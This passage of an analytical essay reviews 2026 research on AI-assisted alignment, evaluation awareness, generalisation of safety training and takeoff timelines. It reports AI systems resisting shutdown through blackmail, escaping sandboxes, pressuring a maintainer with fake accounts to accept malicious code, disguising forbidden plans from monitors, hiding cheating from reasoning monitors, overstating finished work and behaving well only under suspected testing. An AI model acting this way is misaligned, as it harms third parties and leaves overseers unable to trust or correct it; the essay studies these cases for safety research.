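Chen and colleagues paid 28 people to compete with the agents. The participants had an average of two and a half years' experience in technical AI safety, and each had written a paper on at least one of the failures. They spent up to eight hours on each idea and submitted 30 ideas covering seven failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. On jailbreaks, for example, the best human idea that passed the capability check closed 10% of the gap, while the agents' best method closed 67%.

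This doesn't show that the agents are better researchers. The people had to submit a written plan without trying it, and Anthropic then implemented it. For three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and got a positive score. The people might have fixed their ideas after seeing one result, but each team of agents could try about 150 methods and keep the best. Chen and colleagues accept that this isn't a direct comparison, but they think it supports a division of labour in which people build the tests, agents find promising methods, and people refine them.

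Human ideas didn't help the agents either. In 30 runs, agents started from a researcher's idea, which they could then change or abandon. They did about as well as agents that chose their own direction in 30 other runs. Giving five agents five different human ideas made their methods more varied at first, but the methods converged within about 20 attempts and the agents did no better.

This seems to conflict with the April study, where different starting directions helped a lot. One difference is that the August agents all began with a survey of published research, so even those that chose their own direction were building on human ideas. On deception, the best human and agent ideas were basically the same, which was to train the model to give the same answer under pressure as without it. The result shows that one more human idea adds little once agents have read the literature, but not that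 they could have managed without the literature.

Quick experiments also make it less important to start with a good idea. Suppose one idea in 20 works. If each attempt takes half an hour, an agent choosing at random will need ten hours on average to find one that works. If each attempt takes a month, it will need 20 months, and someone who can guess which ideas are promising becomes extremely valuable. Anthropic's suggestion that running many experiments might make up for poor judgement therefore applies best to failures that researchers can reproduce quickly in small models.

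Chen and colleagues see the same limit. Some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days, and researchers may need many long runs to measure them reliably. They worry that alignment will then improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get.

### Rule-breaking in the second study

The August agents had less opportunity to cheat, because they submitted trained models rather than answers and couldn't read the hidden test. A monitoring model still caught rule-breaking in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 cases an agent resubmitted the same method, hoping for a luckier score. In ten it created training data that imitated a test's format, and in eight it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. (Some attempts did more than one of these.)

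Only one of the 39 reached the top three for its failure, and that was a lucky repeat of a method that already worked. None of the 39 is among the methods the study reported. The true rate could be higher than 2.4%, since that figure counts only what the monitor caught. Chen and colleagues also say that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and that an agent more determined to get a high score might manipulate the tests.

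Most of this cheating was fairly easy to recognise because the rules defined what counted as cheating. Bowkis and colleagues worry more about unnoticed errors, including honest ones, in research without clear tests.

### Training a slightly stronger model

In most of the August experiments, a strong AI improved much weaker ones, but plans for an alignment MVP need each AI to help align a stronger successor. In an early attempt at this, Chen and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5 to reduce all ten failures at once in an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, which was slightly more capable than Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5 could create training data but couldn't change the training method.

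In about 60 hours, it tried more than 50 solutions. The best one used only about 2,400 training examples and closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training.

This is impressive, but it leaves out most of what makes the plan difficult. The two models were very close in ability, scoring 156 and 158 on an index of general capability. The unfinished model had already received some alignment training. Sonnet 5 also optimised for the same kind of audit that produced the final score, so there was no separate test like the one in the main experiments. Most importantly, the audit tested for ten known failures in a model that wasn't trying to defeat it. Nobody asked Sonnet 5 to judge whether its successor was scheming, which an overall safety assessment would require.

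### Choosing experiments and finishing long tasks

Leike had thought that alignment researchers would need to work on automating the choice of experiments, but general progress in machine learning has already partly automated it. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models choose experiments for eight unpublished AI research problems. The problems included one area of alignment, which was how to make models resist adversarial prompts.

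In Jaffe and Sherburn's tests, the model proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI wrote and ran all the code. The 24 human experts who attempted the problems worked with the same coding AI, which kept programming skill out of the comparison. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one advanced chip. Jaffe and Sherburn compared the models with the best expert attempt on each problem.

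The main measure was how much computing time a researcher needs to reach a given result. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts, so it would need about 17 hours of computing time to match a result that took them 40. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37. The leading models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

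Their final results have improved much more slowly, doubling relative to the experts' about every 15 months with no sign of acceleration. So the recent gain has mainly been in reaching good results sooner. Jaffe and Sherburn also chose problems that are easy to check and give quick feedback. They count picking interesting problems as part of research taste, but TasteVal doesn't measure that skill.

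Models can also work alone for longer. METR measures this with a "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put the horizon at up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025 it was about an hour. They estimate that it now doubles about every 3.6 months, which would multiply it by ten in a year. In January, METR (2026) had found that it had doubled about every seven months since GPT-2, which would multiply it by only 3.3 in a year.

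A 27-hour horizon covers much ordinary alignment research, such as implementing a method and comparing it with a few others. But a model that succeeds half the time is much more useful if somebody can tell which attempts succeeded. The 27-hour figure comes mostly from software tasks, and Epoch AI likewise found that AI progress has accelerated mainly in programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check the answers.

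### Choosing the problem and the test

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in Import AI (2026) that the only meaningful role people played in the April study was proposing research directions. By August, the agents no longer seemed to need that help. But in both studies, people also decided which problem mattered and what would count as solving it. Wen and colleagues expect designing good tests to become the main bottleneck in alignment research.

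Models have so far done badly at designing new tests. When METR asked them to design tests of AI ability, its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Chen and colleagues also note that agents have nothing to optimise when a failure is too new or rare for anyone to have built a test. They suggest training a model to predict which failures the next generation will have, or having AIs turn a few examples of a new failure into a realistic test. If either works, people will have less of this design work to do.

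Models are also poor at deciding which alignment projects are worth doing. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced safety researchers to compare research proposals written by an AI. The researchers often disagreed, so the final set has only 92 pairs, for which they felt confident and gave the two proposals clearly different scores. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' choices 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers and 50% for guessing.

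The margin of error for each model is about ten points, so Fable 5 may have been barely better than guessing. It did better, at 69%, when the two proposals addressed different questions. Baig and colleagues think that future models could close the gap. Nobody carried out the proposals to see which worked better, so the scores measure only agreement with the researchers. A model could score badly because it is right where the researchers are wrong, although there is no particular evidence of that.

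TASTE and TasteVal gave nearly opposite results. Models are better than experts at choosing the next experiment when they have a score that measures their progress, but worse than experts at choosing between safety projects when they have no such feedback.

### Can AI do the theory?

Mathematics is an important exception to the idea that AI is only good at research with quick experiments. The Riemann proof was one example. Another came on 23 November 2026, when Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP. The question of whether VP equals VNP is an algebraic relative of P versus NP and had been open since the late 1970s. Both proofs have versions that the Lean proof-checker can verify. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson wrote about the proofs that month.

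The result concerns two similar formulas, the determinant and the permanent. For a two-by-two table with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* below, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. There are fast ways to calculate the determinant of larger tables, but the proofs show that calculating the permanent using only additions and multiplications takes a number of steps that grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the table.

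Nobody could have found this by trying 150 methods and seeing which scored highest. If AI can answer questions like this, it can probably answer many precise questions in alignment theory, most of which have received far less human attention. Examples include whether an estimation method beats sampling on a certain kind of neural network, and whether every agent that meets some condition must have learned a model of its world. People wouldn't have to trust the AI's motives, because Lean checks every step of the proof. They would only have to make sure that the theorem stated in Lean is the one they meant.

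That last condition is much harder to meet in alignment. Mathematicians had agreed for decades on what VP ≠ VNP means. By contrast, an AI could correctly prove that the signal from Wentworth's radio device has zero correlation with the secret, and the device could still leak the secret.

AI could still help people find better definitions. Someone who suspected that zero correlation was too weak a definition could ask an AI to prove that an eavesdropper learns nothing from a device that meets it. The AI would fail, and might quickly find the counterexample, a device that leaks the square of the signal. A theorist who can test a definition in an hour instead of a month can reject many more bad ones. But the theorist has to think of the right properties to test, and nobody knows the full list for something like human values.

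There is less evidence of AI doing alignment theory than of AI doing mathematics. The clearest case is ARC's contest, where one entrant's AI tools did most of the work, but people had supplied the problem and a precise score. For conceptual research, the closest evidence is another of METR's tasks, in which models did worse than people at rating philosophical arguments. Newsroom America doesn't report by how much, and rating an argument is easier to test than inventing a new concept. Nobody has yet shown that AI can do conceptual alignment research, though these results don't rule it out.

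Given these results, a researcher with an extra year would probably achieve more by building tests for a failure that has none than by inventing training methods for one that already has several good tests. Agents that cost about $4 an hour in the August study compete with researchers on training methods, and they could start using new tests straight away. A theorist has a similar reason to leave well-posed problems to AI and work on stating the vague ones precisely.

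## Whether current alignment methods hold up in more capable models

The case for incremental alignment work depends on whether fixing a failure in today's models also makes the next ones more trustworthy, because people plan to use those next models as alignment researchers. Building a test for a failure is also much more useful if the fix carries over. Anthropic's safety training has already fallen short in a new generation of Claude, and the company's attempt to fix that training is some of the best evidence that alignment training can carry over to new situations.

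### Why training for chatbots wasn't enough

In 2025 Anthropic put models from several companies into fictional dilemmas, and some of them blackmailed an engineer to avoid a shutdown. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trace Claude's misbehaviour mainly to a gap in its safety training, nearly all of which consisted of conversations in which Claude had no tools. This was enough for a chatbot, but by then people were also using Claude as an agent that could act on its own. Kutasov and colleagues think that in situations its safety training doesn't cover, a model falls back on what it learned from internet text, including science fiction about dangerous AIs. Consistent with this, Claude behaved worse when the story gave the AI a different name.

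They tried several repairs on Claude Sonnet 4, which finished its initial training before Anthropic published the dilemmas and so couldn't have read about them. The table shows how often it then misbehaved, averaged over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. (A token is a word or part of one.)

| Extra training | Misbehaved |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| 30 million tokens of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas | 15% |
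| Similar dilemmas, with the AI explaining its values | 3% |
| 85 million tokens of the same kind | about 1% |
| 3 million tokens of ethical advice to users | about 1% |

Claude improved a lot when training showed it the reasons for the right action, but barely improved from thousands of examples of the action alone. The most encouraging result came from training Claude to give advice, because this training doesn't resemble the tests. The user faces the dilemma, and Claude only says what it thinks they should do. This worked as well as the largest set of dilemmas that imitated the tests, with 1/28 of the text, and gave the best overall result on a separate automated audit. Training on the imitation dilemmas reduced misbehaviour on the tests but not on the audit.

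Anthropic's released models show the same difference. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on imitation dilemmas, and the model almost never blackmailed anyone in the test. But in situations unlike its training, it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had the newer training. The blackmail test alone would have suggested that Sonnet 4.5 was fixed.

### Does the improvement last?

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why) and on stories of AIs behaving well. In one experiment, this cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The benefit lasted through a later round of reinforcement learning, but this was a fairly easy test because that round rewarded harmless behaviour. Much of the training that makes models more capable instead rewards correct answers in subjects like maths and coding.

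OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes an experiment on three copies of a model about the size of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's older reasoning models. One copy was trained on 230,000 documents about AIs choosing well, another on as many about AIs choosing badly, and the third on neither. All three were then trained to reason using maths, coding and similar problems, with no safety training. On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the copy trained on good examples did best and the copy trained on bad ones did worst, as expected. When the copies had to act as agents, their results did not differ significantly. On one chat test, the copy trained on bad examples behaved better than the copy trained on good ones.

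The two companies used different documents, which may explain some of the disagreement. OpenAI also suggests that 340 million tokens may have been too few, although Anthropic saw an effect from 14 million tokens of stories. I think the later training is a more likely explanation, since OpenAI's didn't reward good conduct.

Anthropic has used its methods in every released model since Opus 4.5 and seen improvements, but it changed other parts of their training too.

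Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, found that two models with identical alignment training can end up with different values if they were first trained on different documents. Developers can use this to steer a model, but it also means they can't tell which values a model learned from its training examples just by seeing it behave well on them.

Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team is less hopeful than his colleagues. In December, he wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with *Teaching Claude Why*, where most variants worked much less well than the best one. This is Lindsey's judgement rather than a measured rate, but he has seen much stronger models than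 Sonnet 4. Kutasov and colleagues have no systematic evidence on how their methods scale, though they haven't seen the methods weaken so far.

### From 39% to 3.1%

The largest recent improvement in a leading model's behavior came between June and November 2026. Anthropic tested its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment meant to limit what a model can reach. Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios. Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%, according to Pogorelec (2026) in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. Lower capability doesn't explain the drop, since METR (2026) judged Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Anthropic's September model on tasks with checkable answers.

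Mythos 5's alignment had plenty of room to improve. In July the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave the model a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with internet access. In nine of 43 runs it went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. Anthropic afterwards raised its assessment of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low".

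Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the exercise in simulation. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. This raises doubts about any method that relies on teaching a model ethics, because Mythos 5's correct answers about harm did not stop it from attacking.

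Newer Claude models attacked less in these replays, but they also said more often that they were in a test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the drop in attacks.

### Models that suspect a test

A pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases, according to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). To see why this matters, let *a* be the share of scenarios in which a model suspects a test, *s* its rate of rule-breaking when it does, and *u* its rate when it doesn't. The rate that researchers observe is

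*v* = *as* + (1 − *a*)*u*.

Suppose *v* is 3.1% and *a* is 96%. If suspicion makes no difference, *u* is also 3.1%. But if the model never breaks the rules when it suspects a test, all the rule-breaking happens in the other 4% of scenarios, and *u* is 3.1/4, or about 78%. The values of *v* and *a* come from different tests, so neither value of *u* is an estimate for Mythos 5.2. When a model suspects a test in nearly every scenario, a low observed rate of rule-breaking is very weak evidence of how it behaves when it suspects nothing.

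A model can consider that something might be a test without changing its behaviour, though. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a narrower measure, which Anthropic made by examining the model's internal activity. Awareness of a test seemed to shape a real choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, up from 32% for the earlier Opus 5.

If such awareness had prevented rule-breaking in a random 43% of the sandbox scenarios, Mythos 5's rate would have fallen from 39% to about 22%, not to 3.1%. So part of the improvement is probably real. Awareness could explain the rest only if it was concentrated in the scenarios where the model would otherwise have broken out, which is quite possible because a tempting opportunity to break the rules looks like a test.

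cheema complains that Anthropic barely estimates how awareness changes the model's behaviour, or even in which direction. The direction isn't obvious. Mythos 5 often concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated, and then attacked them. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when a model thinks it is in a simulation, since it may be just as wrong about that when the targets are real. Good behaviour from a model that suspects a test deserves less weight, because a badly aligned model would also have reason to behave well.

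### When training hides the problem

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior*, a March 2025 OpenAI study by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, shows how a model can appear safer while still misbehaving. The researchers used one model to monitor another's written reasoning as the second learned to solve coding tasks. The reasoning often revealed plans to cheat. When the researchers penalised the second model for reasoning that the monitor flagged, it eventually stopped writing down that it intended to cheat but still cheated often, and the monitor missed it. They advise developers not to put strong pressure of this kind on models' written reasoning.

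This is direct evidence for Wentworth's worry that training removes the faults people can see and leaves the others. It also shows why developers should avoid training against the signal they use to detect a problem.

Written reasoning is becoming less informative even without such penalties. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's findings, describes how OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems without writing out any steps. The hardest problems it solved this way would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the hardest that the best earlier model solved would take the same student six. Shah and Farquhar's argument that models must reason in writing on hard tasks still applies, but only to harder tasks than before.

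AISI also told models to try to escape a simulated sandbox while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of runs. When it tried, it succeeded unnoticed about three times as often as earlier models. This test measures what the model can do when told to escape, while the 3.1% figure measures what it does unasked, so the results don't conflict. But if monitors catch fewer escapes, developers have to rely more on the model not attempting them.

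### Telling progress from better test-taking

Real progress should show up in situations that developers didn't train on and that the model believes are real. *Teaching Claude Why* has a good design for checking the first condition. Its separate audit distinguished the advice training from the imitation dilemmas, which the original tests alone couldn't do.

To check the other condition, researchers can run the same scenario with stronger and weaker signs that it is real, and see whether the model's behaviour changes. AISI tried a version of this with Mythos 5 and found that telling it the target was a real, unrelated person didn't reduce its attacks. Researchers can also try suppressing a model's internal signals of being in a test. If the model then breaks rules much more often, its earlier low rate was partly a response to being tested. If it doesn't, the low rate is more likely to hold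 in real use, provided the researchers suppressed the right signals.

Neither check shows whether a method will work on the next generation. To test this, a developer could choose a method in advance, apply it unchanged to a more capable model, and compare the result with a copy of that model that didn't receive the method. The automated researchers' fixes for ten measured failures passed a small version of this test, on models up to 4.7 times larger. For leading models, developers still rely on past experience. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) cites the company's experience with earlier models as one reason to think that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely in newer ones. It also lists as a limitation that a model's tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

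### What a research assistant needs

Tests for blackmail and sandbox escapes measure general good conduct. A model could pass all of them and still be a poor alignment researcher, because it could do sloppy work and describe it as finished.

People who know current models well disagree about how well aligned they are. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, which began as an internal Anthropic document, calls most current language models "pretty well aligned". Ryan Greenblatt disagreed in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), arguing that current models oversell their work and cut corners on hard tasks. He has guessed that ordinary methods could cut the risk of a takeover from 50% to 5%, but his criticism is about the kind of work he would want AIs to do for that to happen.

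Overselling does the most damage on hard tasks. Suppose an AI succeeds at a fraction *q* of its tasks and always reports its successes, but also claims success in a fraction *d* of its failures. The chance that a claimed success is real is

*q* / [*q* + (1 − *q*)*d*].

If *d* is 29%, the rate at which GPT-5.5 lied about finishing impossible coding tasks, then about 97% of claimed successes are real on easy tasks, where *q* is 90%, but only 28% are real on hard tasks, where *q* is 10%. Reducing *d* to 3% would raise the figure for hard tasks to 79%, even if the AI got no better at the research. Making an AI more honest about failure can therefore help a research team as much as making it much more capable.

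The best evidence that alignment training carries over doesn't cover training on research that is hard to check. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't believe their methods would stop a model from learning to reward hack in training that encourages it, and training on such research would encourage it. Still, if training on advice can change how a model acts, training for honesty on checkable problems might change how it reports on uncheckable ones, and that is worth testing.

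Effort is harder to measure than honesty, because a model that didn't try looks much like one that couldn't do the task. Researchers could give a model problems whose answers they know, and tell it in half the runs that nobody will be able to check its work. If it does worse in those runs, it was capable of better work. A model might recognise this as a test, so researchers should also audit its everyday work, choosing which reports to check only after it has finished them so that nothing distinguishes those reports while it is working. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of its reports are misleading, they would need to check about 300 chosen at random and find nothing wrong. That is feasible for short experiments but very expensive for month-long projects.

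An honest, hard-working model can still have poor judgement. In a biology exercise, Mythos 5.2 showed "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", according to Anthropic's system card (quoted in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz 2026). For example, it overestimated how novel small variations on existing work were. In June, METR (2026) saw Mythos 5 focus on poorly chosen measures of success in an open-ended research task. These are the innocent mistakes that worry Dai, and training a model to be honest won't remove them.

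Someone doing incremental work to prepare for AIs that do research should therefore spend less of the year lowering blackmail rates further and more of it finding out whether models work hard and report honestly when nobody can easily check. If models don't improve at this from one generation to the next, people can still use them for research with clear tests, but will have to do more of the conceptual work themselves.

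## Whether there will be enough time and effort for AI-assisted alignment

Even with AIs that work hard and report honestly, alignment research will fall behind if the AIs speed up capabilities research more, or if companies mostly give them other work.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that at today's pace dangerous AI is six years of research away, while the alignment research needed to make it safe would take twelve. If AI makes capabilities research *a* times faster and alignment research *b* times faster, alignment is ready in time only if

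12/*b* < 6/*a*,

which means *b* has to be more than twice *a*. If AI makes both ten times faster, dangerous AI arrives in about seven months and the alignment research takes about fourteen. People are still too late, but the delay they need has shrunk from six years to about seven months. So AI help can make a short delay much more valuable even when it doesn't change which research finishes first.

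### Two feedback loops

In *AI for AI safety* (2025), Carlsmith describes the same race as one between two feedback loops. In the capabilities loop, better AIs speed up the research that makes AIs better. In the safety loop, people make more capable AIs safe to use with help from AIs they can already use safely. People keep control if the safety loop outpaces the capabilities loop or helps them restrain it. Carlsmith expects disaster if human labour limits alignment research but not capabilities research, at least when alignment is fairly hard and nobody slows down much.

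The safety loop includes more than alignment research. AIs could fix software before a rogue AI exploits it, or help inspectors check that a rival developer has stopped training a model. Such inspections would make it easier for companies and governments to agree on a slowdown. But a slowdown would also hold back the safety loop, because alignment researchers would have to work with only the AIs they already have.

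One critic denies that there is a safety loop in the same sense as a capabilities loop. The two are certainly asymmetrical, because a more capable AI is usually a better capabilities researcher, but a safer AI isn't necessarily better at alignment research. A safer AI helps mainly because people can trust it with more of the work.

Carlsmith hopes for a "sweet spot", a period when AIs are capable enough to improve safety radically but can't yet take over, given the precautions people have taken. If people can slow down for only a limited time, he thinks there is a good case for doing so during this period. In the example above, a month's delay then gives people ten months' worth of alignment research, rather than the one month's worth they would get from an earlier delay.

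He doesn't consider this decisive. Slowing down early might give people practice that makes a later slowdown easier, and a company that races towards dangerous capabilities while promising to slow down at the last moment invites scepticism. AIs in the sweet spot could also drive rapid progress in capabilities. There may be no sweet spot, or people may pass through it too quickly to use it.

The Riemann proof is some evidence that AIs can do useful research before they can take over, but that period may be short. Christiano, who expected useful AI research to come well before a takeover, now thinks AIs could take over within 6 to 12 months. He wants a pause until alignment and security are much better, as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time*.

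Carlsmith also lists more mundane ways to fail. There may be too little data for training AIs to do alignment research, or nobody may do the tedious preparation. People might build an alignment MVP but not have enough time to use it, or not give it enough computing power, money and staff. He considers these problems extremely serious and has no "fancy responses" to them. Researchers can start on the data and the preparation this year, but company leaders and governments control most of the rest.

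### Is capabilities research easier to automate?

Wei Dai argued, in reply to Carlsmith, that capabilities research may be inherently easier to automate because companies can check it against revenue or chip production. He added that capabilities researchers can recover from almost any failure and try again, while a sufficiently bad alignment failure is permanent.

People have no agreed way to estimate this risk, so the developers who worry about it least will push ahead fastest. Dai concluded that society needs norms or laws to slow them down. Carlsmith basically agreed and said he was very worried about the least cautious developers.

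The gap may be smaller than it looks if, as Carlsmith hopes, demand for AI in other sciences makes companies solve some of the same problems. A commenter on his work gave an example from biology. They had found two figures for how long the body takes to reabsorb a chemical that nerve cells release, about 1 millisecond and about 10. Each measurement was repeatable, so repeating the experiments wouldn't explain the difference. The commenter thought one of the methods didn't measure what its users assumed. Biologists constantly have to notice mistakes like this, so a company that wants to sell an AI biologist has a reason to train it to do the same.

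The same commenter raised a harder problem. People can usually check an AI's claim that a paper is missing a specific important idea, but they can't check its claim that nothing is missing. Carlsmith replied that asking an AI for a better model design has the same problem, as long as the AI isn't scheming. That is true, but a company that never hears about a better design just makes slower progress, while one that never hears about a flaw in its safety assessment might deploy a dangerous AI.

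Other differences favour alignment. Capabilities research often needs a lot of computing power, so extra AI labour may speed it up less than it speeds up alignment research. Many alignment projects also consist of tasks that take minutes or hours, which AIs can do long before they can manage projects that take months. These advantages mostly help with experiments on current models, and they don't resolve Dai's worry about research that people can't check.

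It would help to know how much AI is speeding up alignment research compared with capabilities research. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) discusses METR's estimate that Anthropic is now making AI progress about twice as fast as it has historically, though METR would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Without a similar estimate for alignment research, nobody can tell which kind of research AI is speeding up more.

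### What today's researchers are for

Buck Shlegeris, who leads Redwood Research, argued in 2022 that the job of today's alignment researchers depends heavily on the speed of takeoff, the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. In a slow takeoff, AI is a very big deal before it is dangerous. Alignment problems show up in ordinary products, and many more people start working on them. Today's researchers mainly do preparatory work for these newcomers and look for problems they would otherwise miss. In a fast takeoff, the danger never becomes much more obvious than it is now, so the people who are already worried have to solve the problem themselves.

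This seems to favour incremental work if takeoff is slow and a complete solution if it is fast, but AI help complicates the comparison. Suppose AIs make alignment research ten times faster until dangerous systems arrive. Two years of this would produce 20 years' worth of research, and two months would produce 20 months' worth. A slow takeoff therefore also gives AIs time to finish theory that people have started, which makes starting it more valuable. A fast takeoff leaves more of the theory to people, who need enough years beforehand to do it.

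Researchers may not have enough time for AI-assisted alignment. Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, now all think that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. By this they mean, roughly, AI researchers so capable that a company would rather rely entirely on them than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. Previously, even the group's most bullish member gave this only a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

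Late 2026 doesn't fit neatly into either of Shlegeris's cases. AI is already a very big deal, and companies do a lot of work on their models' bad behaviour, as he expected in a slow takeoff, but the last stage could still be fast. Ten years ago, expecting a fast takeoff was a good reason to work on a complete solution. It is a much weaker reason if the takeoff is expected next year, because serial research of the kind Soares describes would barely have begun by then.

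### Will companies use their AIs for alignment?

Michael Dickens, a critic of plans to have AIs help align their successors, doubts that companies will follow through. He argues that if it makes sense to assign most human-level AIs to alignment, it should also make sense to assign most human researchers to it, yet only a small percentage of researchers at AI companies work on it. He thinks companies are more likely to use AIs the way they use people, with nearly all of them speeding up capabilities.

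Competition makes this worse. When a company first builds human-level AI, its closest rival will probably be a few months behind. The leader can say it has to keep advancing capabilities to stay ahead, and Dickens expects it to keep saying so until its AI is powerful enough to kill everyone. Companies might answer that current models aren't very dangerous and that they will change their priorities when models become dangerous. Dickens would find this easier to believe if the companies were less reckless now.

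A comment defending Anthropic in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) shows why this argument has no natural end. If things have an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic develops AI quickly, but only a 60% chance when somebody else does, stopping alone is a bad bet. The numbers are illustrative, but if they are about right, stopping alone will still be a bad bet next year, when the AIs are stronger.

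One person replied to Dickens that companies might not need to change their priorities much. If a company keeps spending 5% of its resources on alignment, AI makes that 5% more productive as the problem gets harder. This could be enough, depending on how much harder it gets.

The share of labour that goes to alignment still makes a big difference. Imagine a company with 1,000 researchers, 50 of them in alignment, whose AIs raise its total research labour to the equivalent of 10,000 people. If alignment keeps its 5%, it gets the equivalent of 500 people and capabilities gets 9,500. If the company instead splits its labour evenly, each gets 5,000. Alignment then has ten times as much labour, while capabilities loses a little under half. Because alignment starts with so little, moving labour to it helps alignment far more, in proportion, than it slows capabilities.

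Figures are hard to find, especially for computing power, where the best known is the 20% that OpenAI promised its Superalignment team and reportedly never delivered. Anthropic has given some figures for staff. According to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026), the company had recently moved dozens of technical employees from advancing its models to alignment and security, and is now moving more than 100 others to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards.

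This is good evidence against the strongest form of Dickens's prediction, since a leading company changed its priorities while still racing. It doesn't show what share of Anthropic's labour goes to alignment, because the people who were moved also work on security and misuse, and Anthropic's AIs do much of its research.

For now, the number of people may matter more than the number of AIs. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August, AI agents there were working six hours for every employee hour, and human attention had become the bottleneck. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. If alignment teams have the same problem, giving them more agents without more people to direct and check them will increase their output by less than it increases the hours worked.

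### A six-week delay and a two-week wait

Amodei didn't think a pause made sense in 2023, because researchers couldn't learn much about the dangers from models that weak. He compared studying them to experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. He now calls current models an almost endless "gold mine" of insight into alignment, and thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. This is close to Carlsmith's argument for slowing down in the sweet spot.

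On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted to improve its alignment methods and the security of its model weights first. He called the delay very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. Smaller experiments continue, and Amodei expects them to make up some, but far from all, of the lost time.

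A commenter asked whether Anthropic might have reached a natural break and planned to spend the time on later stages of training anyway. Another thought somebody would expose such a trick. Outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's could also check for this, and Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has begun working with some such evaluators.

A real delay can still have little effect on when dangerous AI arrives. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) puts the effect of a six-week delay at a median of two to three days, or at most 7% of the delay, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic continues its research during the delay.

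The six weeks help incremental work much more than those few days suggest. Anthropic can spend all six weeks preparing the alignment training for one model. Its automated researchers spent no more than 48 hours on each attempt to fix a known failure, so there is time for about 20 attempts in a row. Six weeks is very little time for somebody trying to find the right definition of human values.

Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model for capabilities research. Amodei wants legislation to require 60 to 90 days at first, and let a government agency increase this. The AI Futures Project's estimates show what such rules would do if companies followed them throughout takeoff:

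| Rule | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model to estimate that a 14-day wait for every new AI model would delay superintelligence by 37 days, and a 60-day wait by 126 days. The delays from each wait add up slowly because researchers keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

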